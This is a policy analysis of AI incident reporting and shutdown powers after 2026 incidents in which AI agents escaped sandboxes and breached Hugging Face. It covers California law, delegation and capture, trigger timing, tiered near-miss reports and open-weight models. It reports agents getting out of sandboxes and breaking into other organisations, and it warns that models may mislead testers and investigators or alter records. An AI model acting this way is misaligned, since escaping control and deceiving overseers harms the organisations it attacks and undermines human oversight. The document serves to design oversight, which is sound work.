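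Governor Newsom's September order sought advice on how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hackings like the recent ones (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). It also required state agencies to consider outside safety evaluators and a "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous AI. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar shutdown requirement, in 2024.

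Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which the state's Government Operations Agency prepared with the emergency office and four outside experts. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds details such as the proposed reporting deadline. Most of what the state has announced is still only a proposal:

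| Subject | Law by early December 2026 | Proposal in the November report |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents to report | SB 53's four kinds | More kinds of incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Safety standards | Large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks | The state sets minimum standards |
| Independent checks | A voluntary system under SB 813, starting in January 2027 | Compulsory checks during training, development and deployment |
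| Emergency shutdown | No shutdown power in SB 53 | Developers must show that they can shut a model down, and the state can order them to |
| AI that develops AI | Confidential summaries of the risks of internal use | Disclosure of the computing power used, and a power to impose limits |

The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. In October, Anthropic wrote to Newsom suggesting instead that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). An official could act within hours, while a judge would take longer but would make the state show its evidence first. A law could combine the two, for example by letting an official order a shutdown that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it.

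The intrusion did not produce the two new laws on independent checks, although they came after it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that the Senate had passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 before an Assembly hearing on 1 July, two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework. Under it, organisations that meet the state's requirements will assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The intrusion may have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bills, and the September order required agencies to put both into practice sooner.

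In early December, California therefore did not yet pass the test for real feedback, because nobody could name a rule that had changed because of the incidents. If the legislature widens the definition of a reportable incident, it will be clear which rule changed and which body changed it. It will also be fairly clear which data led to the change, because Newsom referred to the hackings in his order and asked specifically about loss of control. But other pressures also played a part. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, several industry leaders had called for a slowdown, and many people expect Newsom to run for president.

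The known evidence about the intrusion came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and the investigators OpenAI invited, and none came from the reports that SB 53 requires. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack and OpenAI had kept quiet, California might have had no reason to revise the law.

The delay will depend on the legislative procedure. The new legislature meets on 7 December, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, nearly 18 months after the breach became public. An urgent bill could take effect sooner but would need a two-thirds majority. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that Newsom would prefer a special session. However, the decision will probably fall to Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him as governor in January. Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full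 incident reporting and real shutdown authority into the law".

If California amended its definition, the legislatures of New York and Illinois, which use essentially the same one, would have to amend their own laws to match, but California's choices are likely to influence them.

### The case against wide delegated power

The legislature could avoid some of this delay by letting an agency update the definition of a reportable incident. One objection is that voters can't remove an agency's officials if they dislike the result. The R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* makes this argument about an earlier order by Governor Newsom that set conditions for the AI state agencies buy. Newsom issued the order alone, whereas SB 1047 had gone through hearings, public testimony, rewrites and votes before he vetoed it.

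A legislature can keep some control by limiting what it delegates and reserving a veto, as the EU did. Newsom's September order is also less open to the objection, because it asked for advice, which lawmakers can reject, and sped up work on two laws they had already passed. The order planned for December is more open to it, because it would let agencies start preparing for AI laws before the legislature has passed them. Lawmakers may find it awkward to change a plan that agencies have already begun to carry out.

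Delegation also creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. AI companies know far more about their models than officials do, and they can offer those officials much better-paid jobs. The risk extends to independent evaluators. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous, a METR employee, said that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories would keep working with them. The November report suggests that the state could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

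Legislators face lobbying, as the history of SB 53 shows, but they have to vote in public on a weaker law. An agency captured by industry can decide not to update a definition, and few people will notice. Requiring the agency to publish the evidence and reasons for each decision, including a decision to do nothing, would make it harder to weaken a rule this way.

Companies also need to know which rules they will have to follow. A developer may plan a training run many months ahead, which is difficult if an agency can change the developer's duties at any time. Yet legislation isn't always more predictable. EU lawmakers changed the compliance dates for high-risk AI only weeks before the original deadline, after careful companies had already spent money on meeting it. An agency that had to publish its criteria and give six months' notice would have been easier to plan around.

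The last objection is that officials may overreact to a single dramatic event. One event is weak evidence of how often something happens. If a regulator sees one incident of a certain kind in a year, and such incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about one every 40 years to between five and six a year. But legislatures can overreact too, as Congress arguably did with its flying-hours rule after the crash near Buffalo, so keeping power away from agencies doesn't prevent the problem. A legislature's overreaction may even last longer than an agency's, because legislatures rarely return to a law they have just passed. A Californian agency can issue an emergency regulation within days, but it normally lapses after 180 days unless the agency renews it or completes the full procedure.

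The summer's events also included more than one case. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, and OpenAI has told California's attorney general of dozens of other losses of control. These cases are enough to justify asking companies for more information, since an unnecessary reporting duty is a relatively small burden and is easy to repeal. Shutting down a model that many businesses rely on, or limiting a whole field of research, needs stronger evidence.

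The November report would give the state standby authority to limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI once such work creates a material risk of catastrophe, but it adds, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, calls for limits now because it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. Standby authority is the better choice if officials would see the danger coming and could act in time, but at present they would depend largely on what the companies chose to tell them.

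## Designing data access, triggers and authority for AI

A law could set in advance which data companies must provide and how much evidence obliges an authority to act. Officials would then depend less on what companies choose to tell them. Several researchers have proposed such systems for AI, mostly by adapting ones from older industries.

### The main proposals

Zaheed Kara wrote GovAI's policy brief after the incidents of summer 2026. Besides extending reporting to near misses and to incidents inside laboratories, and protecting companies that report early, it recommends that governments:

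- require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss;
- require more reliable ways to trace an action to the AI agent behind it;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

Tracing matters because the victim of an attack may not know whose agent carried it out. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the breach of its systems five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The rule on preserving data matters because a reporting duty can lead firms to keep fewer records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites evidence that firms may do this deliberately if they fear the records will be used in court.

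*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, starts from SB 53. It describes a bargain in which AI companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The report includes how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages risks for years. It also says that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The bargain is currently weak on this point because officials can't verify information that companies aren't required to give them.

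Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and rail. They found that these systems can be designed for learning from mistakes or for holding companies accountable, but that few do both. A company is unlikely to voluntarily report a mistake to an agency that may fine it, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two goals.

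In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) examined 11 reporting systems, most of them run by American agencies. They recommend starting by requiring reports of only a few severe kinds of event, and letting anyone report the rest voluntarily. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) had already proposed combining compulsory and voluntary reports with reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs.

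| Proposal | Who reports | Who receives the reports | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Frontier developers | Authorities under the existing state and EU laws | Independent investigations, repair plans, shared lessons |
| Singer and colleagues | Frontier developers | State government | Checks on companies' claims, evidence for later laws |
| Wei and Heim | Companies, employees, users and others, often through separate channels | Regulators for accountability, other agencies for learning | Penalties and corrections, or shared lessons |
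| Gailmard and colleagues | Developers must report severe events; others may report too | A central office that passes reports to specialist agencies | Action under existing powers, evidence of missing ones |
| Matias and Zhang | Companies throughout the deployment supply chain | New York State | Analysis to a common standard |

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would treat frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power, and use compulsory incident reports to counter threats to national security. That aim would give officials more reason to keep reports secret, which would make it harder for other developers to learn from them.

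### Where the proposals conflict

GovAI would make near-miss reports compulsory. Gailmard and colleagues worry that broad duties would produce many poor reports, so they would begin with severe events. Both positions have merit, but the record of voluntary reporting supports GovAI's. NASA's confidential system for aviation has received over two million reports, but when the American railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies took part, according to Wei and Heim. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data, so they may well behave more like the railways. A compulsory duty could still be narrow if it covered only near misses that are easy to define, such as an agent getting out of its sandbox.

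The proposals also differ on whether the body that learns from a report should be able to punish the company. GovAI wants both candid reports and someone to make developers repair their failures. One way to get both is to require companies to report to a regulator and let employees report confidentially to a body that can't punish, as pilots report to NASA. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. The doctors were only predicting their own behavior, but their answers fit the experience in aviation.

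Compulsory reporting can also make companies more careful before any regulator acts. Wei and Heim describe a study which found that American state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a similar gap, because it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt.

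Another disagreement is over whether developers' reports are enough. In a European Commission poll, consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If AI users behave similarly, the company that runs an app will hear about most problems, but the developer of the underlying model and the government will not. This supports Matias and Zhang's view that the duty to report should extend beyond developers.

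### How long a trigger takes to fire

Suppose a law obliges an authority to investigate once it has received a certain number of reports of the same fault. The average delay in days before the trigger fires is

$$T = \frac{N}{r \times s \times q}$$

where $N$ is the number of reports needed, $r$ is the number of incidents per session, $s$ is the number of sessions per day and $q$ is the share of incidents that someone reports.

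Suppose a chatbot handles ten million sessions a day and causes one incident per ten million sessions, or one a day. If people report 5% of the incidents, the authority receives a report every 20 days and needs 100 days to collect five. If people report 50%, it needs 10 days.

The formula assumes a steady rate. If use doubled every 100 days, for example, the expected number of reports would reach five after about 76 days instead of 100. The wait also varies by chance. With 5% reporting and independent incidents, it has a 95% chance of falling between about 32 and 205 days.

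If a trigger requires $N$ reports and people report a fraction $q$ of incidents, an average of $N/q$ incidents happen by the time it fires. With $N = 5$, that is 100 incidents at 5% reporting and 10 at 50%. The average doesn't depend on how many people use the product, so a popular chatbot reaches the trigger sooner than an obscure one but harms just as many people first. A government can reduce that number only by setting the trigger at fewer reports or by getting people to report a larger share of incidents.

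Frequent updates could also keep the count from reaching five. OpenAI shipped a major update to GPT-4o roughly every 70 days. If the authority restarted the count after each one, it would expect only 3.5 reports per version and would have about a 27% chance of reaching five before the next update. The fault could persist through many updates without triggering an investigation. The count should therefore continue across versions unless the developer shows that an update has removed the fault.

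After the trigger fires, someone has to investigate and an authority has to act. The assumed times in the table are 60 days for an investigation and another 14 for a temporary measure. The assumed time for a full rule is 910 days, about as long as the FDA took to finalise its rule on surgical staplers after proposing it.

| | 5% reported | 50% reported |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for five reports | 100 days | 10 days |
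| Investigation | 60 days | 60 days |
| Total with a temporary measure | 174 days | 84 days |
| Total with a full rule | 1,070 days | 980 days |

A developer releasing updates at GPT-4o's pace would ship about 15 before the full rule arrived with a 5% reporting rate, and about 14 with a 50% rate. The higher reporting rate shortens the process by only 8% if the authority has to make a full rule, but by more than half if it can take a temporary measure. Collecting more data therefore speeds up feedback only slightly unless the authority can also act faster.

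Rulemaking can take even longer. In 2022, Congress passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but left an agency to define the details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A legislature can avoid this delay by putting a usable definition in the law and letting an agency amend it later.

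### Automatic reports and tiers for near misses

The surest way to raise the share of incidents that are reported is to automate reporting. A developer's systems could send the authority a short record whenever an agent contacts a computer outside its sandbox or uses a password that nobody gave it. The systems could also send the number of sessions for each model version, which would supply the denominator that Gailmard and colleagues call essential for interpreting incidents. American rules for self-driving cars are a partial precedent, since they have required developers to submit crash data within one day.

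Automatic reports suit harms that a computer can detect, such as a crash or a forbidden network connection. The authority would still need people to report others, such as a pharmacist following bad advice. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, so the agent must also be unable to alter the records.

An authority that checks data repeatedly also has to allow for false alarms. Suppose it tests every week for an unusual rise in incidents, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{52}$, or about 93%. Sequential analysis keeps the risk over the whole period low by setting a stricter threshold for each check. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American system that searches health records, uses such methods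 to find problems quickly.

Counting near misses can shorten the wait because they are much more common than harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the invented chatbot had 300 near misses a day and people reported 5% of them, five reports would arrive in about eight hours. A five-report trigger would then be far too sensitive, but a threshold of 500 would still be reached in about 33 days, a third of the wait for five reports of harm. The gain depends on the near misses having the same cause as the harm.

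A law could divide incidents into tiers so that companies spend the most effort on the most informative ones. For AI agents, it might look like this:

| Event | Report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An agent seriously harms someone or breaks into another organisation | Short notice within 72 hours, full account later | Independent investigation |
| An agent gets out of its sandbox but reaches nobody else | Individual report within 15 days | The authority decides whether to investigate |
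| A safeguard stops an agent's attempt to get out | Monthly totals for each model version, with the number of sessions | The authority looks for trends |

Wei and Heim use the term "phased mandate" for a short notice followed by a full account. This sequence lets officials respond to an emergency without forcing engineers to guess at the cause.

The tiers need careful wording because companies can dispute vague terms. When American car makers received unclear instructions about which safety documents to hand over, some denied that defects existed or said the defects were unrelated to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same fault the regulator had identified. "Gets out of its sandbox" is harder to dispute than "shows a materially increased catastrophic risk", because an engineer can check the network records to see whether it happened.

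### A duty to answer

If a trigger binds only companies, regulators may leave the companies' reports unread. At the FDA, at least one published drug signal appears to have stayed open for about ten years. Wei and Heim note that regulators may also be reluctant to solicit incident reports if they think the reports will harm their own reputation.

The law could therefore give the authority a deadline too. Within 60 days of a signal, for instance, it would have to publish one of four answers:

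1. It will take no action, for stated reasons.
2. It needs more data, which a named company must provide by a certain date.
3. It will act against one product.
4. It will propose a change to the rules for all of them.

American transport law already imposes a similar duty. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. This doesn't guarantee quick action, and the rule on exploding fuel tanks still took 12 years, but it lets outsiders see who is responsible for the delay. A law could go further by letting people sue when an answer is late. Lawsuits over missed deadlines started several of the overdue air pollution reviews.

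The authority can publish an answer without revealing how to repeat an attack. SB 53 bars California's emergency office from including anything in its yearly report that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Under the same limits, the authority could still publish its decision, its main reasons and the kind of incident involved. The duty would also make the test for real feedback much easier to apply, because each answer would link a signal to a decision and a date.

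Some signals will not warrant action. If officials expect criticism whenever they decide not to act, they may order unnecessary studies to appear responsive. Publishing the data behind each decision would at least let outside researchers defend officials who were right not to act.

### Temporary measures that expire

An authority that acts early enough to prevent harm will usually have to rely on weak evidence, so it will often be wrong. Making its measures temporary limits the harm from these mistakes. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a way of testing agents is dangerous, in which case it will cause $100 million of damage over the next six months. A restriction that would fully prevent the damage costs developers $2 million a month. Over six months, it would cost $12 million and prevent $20 million of expected damage, so it would be worth imposing.

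If the officials are wrong, a measure that expires after six months wastes $12 million, while a permanent rule that nobody repeals wastes $240 million over ten years. An expiry date therefore lets an authority act on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent rule.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend that AI reporting requirements have expiry dates and regular reviews, and that agencies have the power to update them. California could, for example, let its emergency office widen the definition of a reportable incident for 180 days. The change would lapse unless the legislature confirmed it or the office completed full rulemaking. In the meantime, lawmakers could see how many reports came in under the wider definition and how useful they were.

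This is safest to try with reporting duties. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Temporary restrictions on training or selling a model would also need to be open to quick appeal in court.

Officials may keep renewing a measure that has an expiry date because nobody wants to be blamed for letting it lapse. A law could allow only one renewal and require new evidence for it. Companies may also withhold data and wait for the measure to expire, so the countdown to expiry should pause while a company is refusing a lawful request for data.

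Congress could take some of these choices away from the states. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, says the FRONTIER Act combines incident reporting, independent audits and an emergency power with a ban on state laws covering three functions. If the bill passed, states might lose the power to adjust some of their own rules, and a weak federal definition would be harder to correct than California's is now.

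### Floods, small developers and open-weight models

Sorting reports into tiers considerably reduces the workload that critics of broad reporting expect to overwhelm officials. In the earlier example, 20,000 reports a year would keep about 25 people busy. Suppose 200 of them are severe and take 20 hours each, 1,800 are serious near misses that take two hours each, and ten developers report the other 18,000 as monthly totals, with each set taking five hours. The work falls from 40,000 hours a year to 8,200, enough for about five people. Officials would still have to inspect a random sample of the lowest tier, since companies would do the sorting and could hide a serious event among the trivial ones.

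Duplicate reporting duties also waste time. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlapped. A single contact point is simpler. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency.

Small developers have a stronger complaint, because much of the cost of reporting is the same for any company. A reporting system that costs $200,000 a year would take 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $1 billion, but 10% at one that earns $2 million. Gailmard and colleagues also note that large firms may lobby for regulation to hold back competitors. They suggest adjusting the duties to a company's size, technical skill and access to a model's output.

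Exempting every small company would go too far. According to SB 53's findings, which appear in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and new legislation may then be necessary. Matias and Zhang argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to the risk from agents. They would look at how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. Under these criteria, a small company whose agents move money between bank accounts could have to report severe incidents, while one that sells a poetry generator would not. Matias and Zhang also want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. A free government form that fills in the technical details automatically would spare small companies most of the cost.

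Open-weight models are the hardest case, because their developers can't send automatic reports on copies that other people run. Matias and Zhang propose collecting reports from the whole deployment supply chain, which could include the companies that host models, rent out computers or build products. American pesticide monitoring already works roughly this way, with farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories all contributing because a manufacturer can't see what happens on each farm.

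These reports would reveal some of the harm, but an authority can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. It can ask hosting sites to remove the model and can protect likely victims. In 2022, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, began a programme that warns organisations about weaknesses in their systems. According to figures that Gailmard and colleagues cite, it notified more than 7,600 organisations, which dealt with over 3 million weaknesses as a result. A similar programme could warn hospitals that criminals were using a particular open-weight model to attack a certain kind of software. The hospitals could then repair the software even if nobody identified the attackers.
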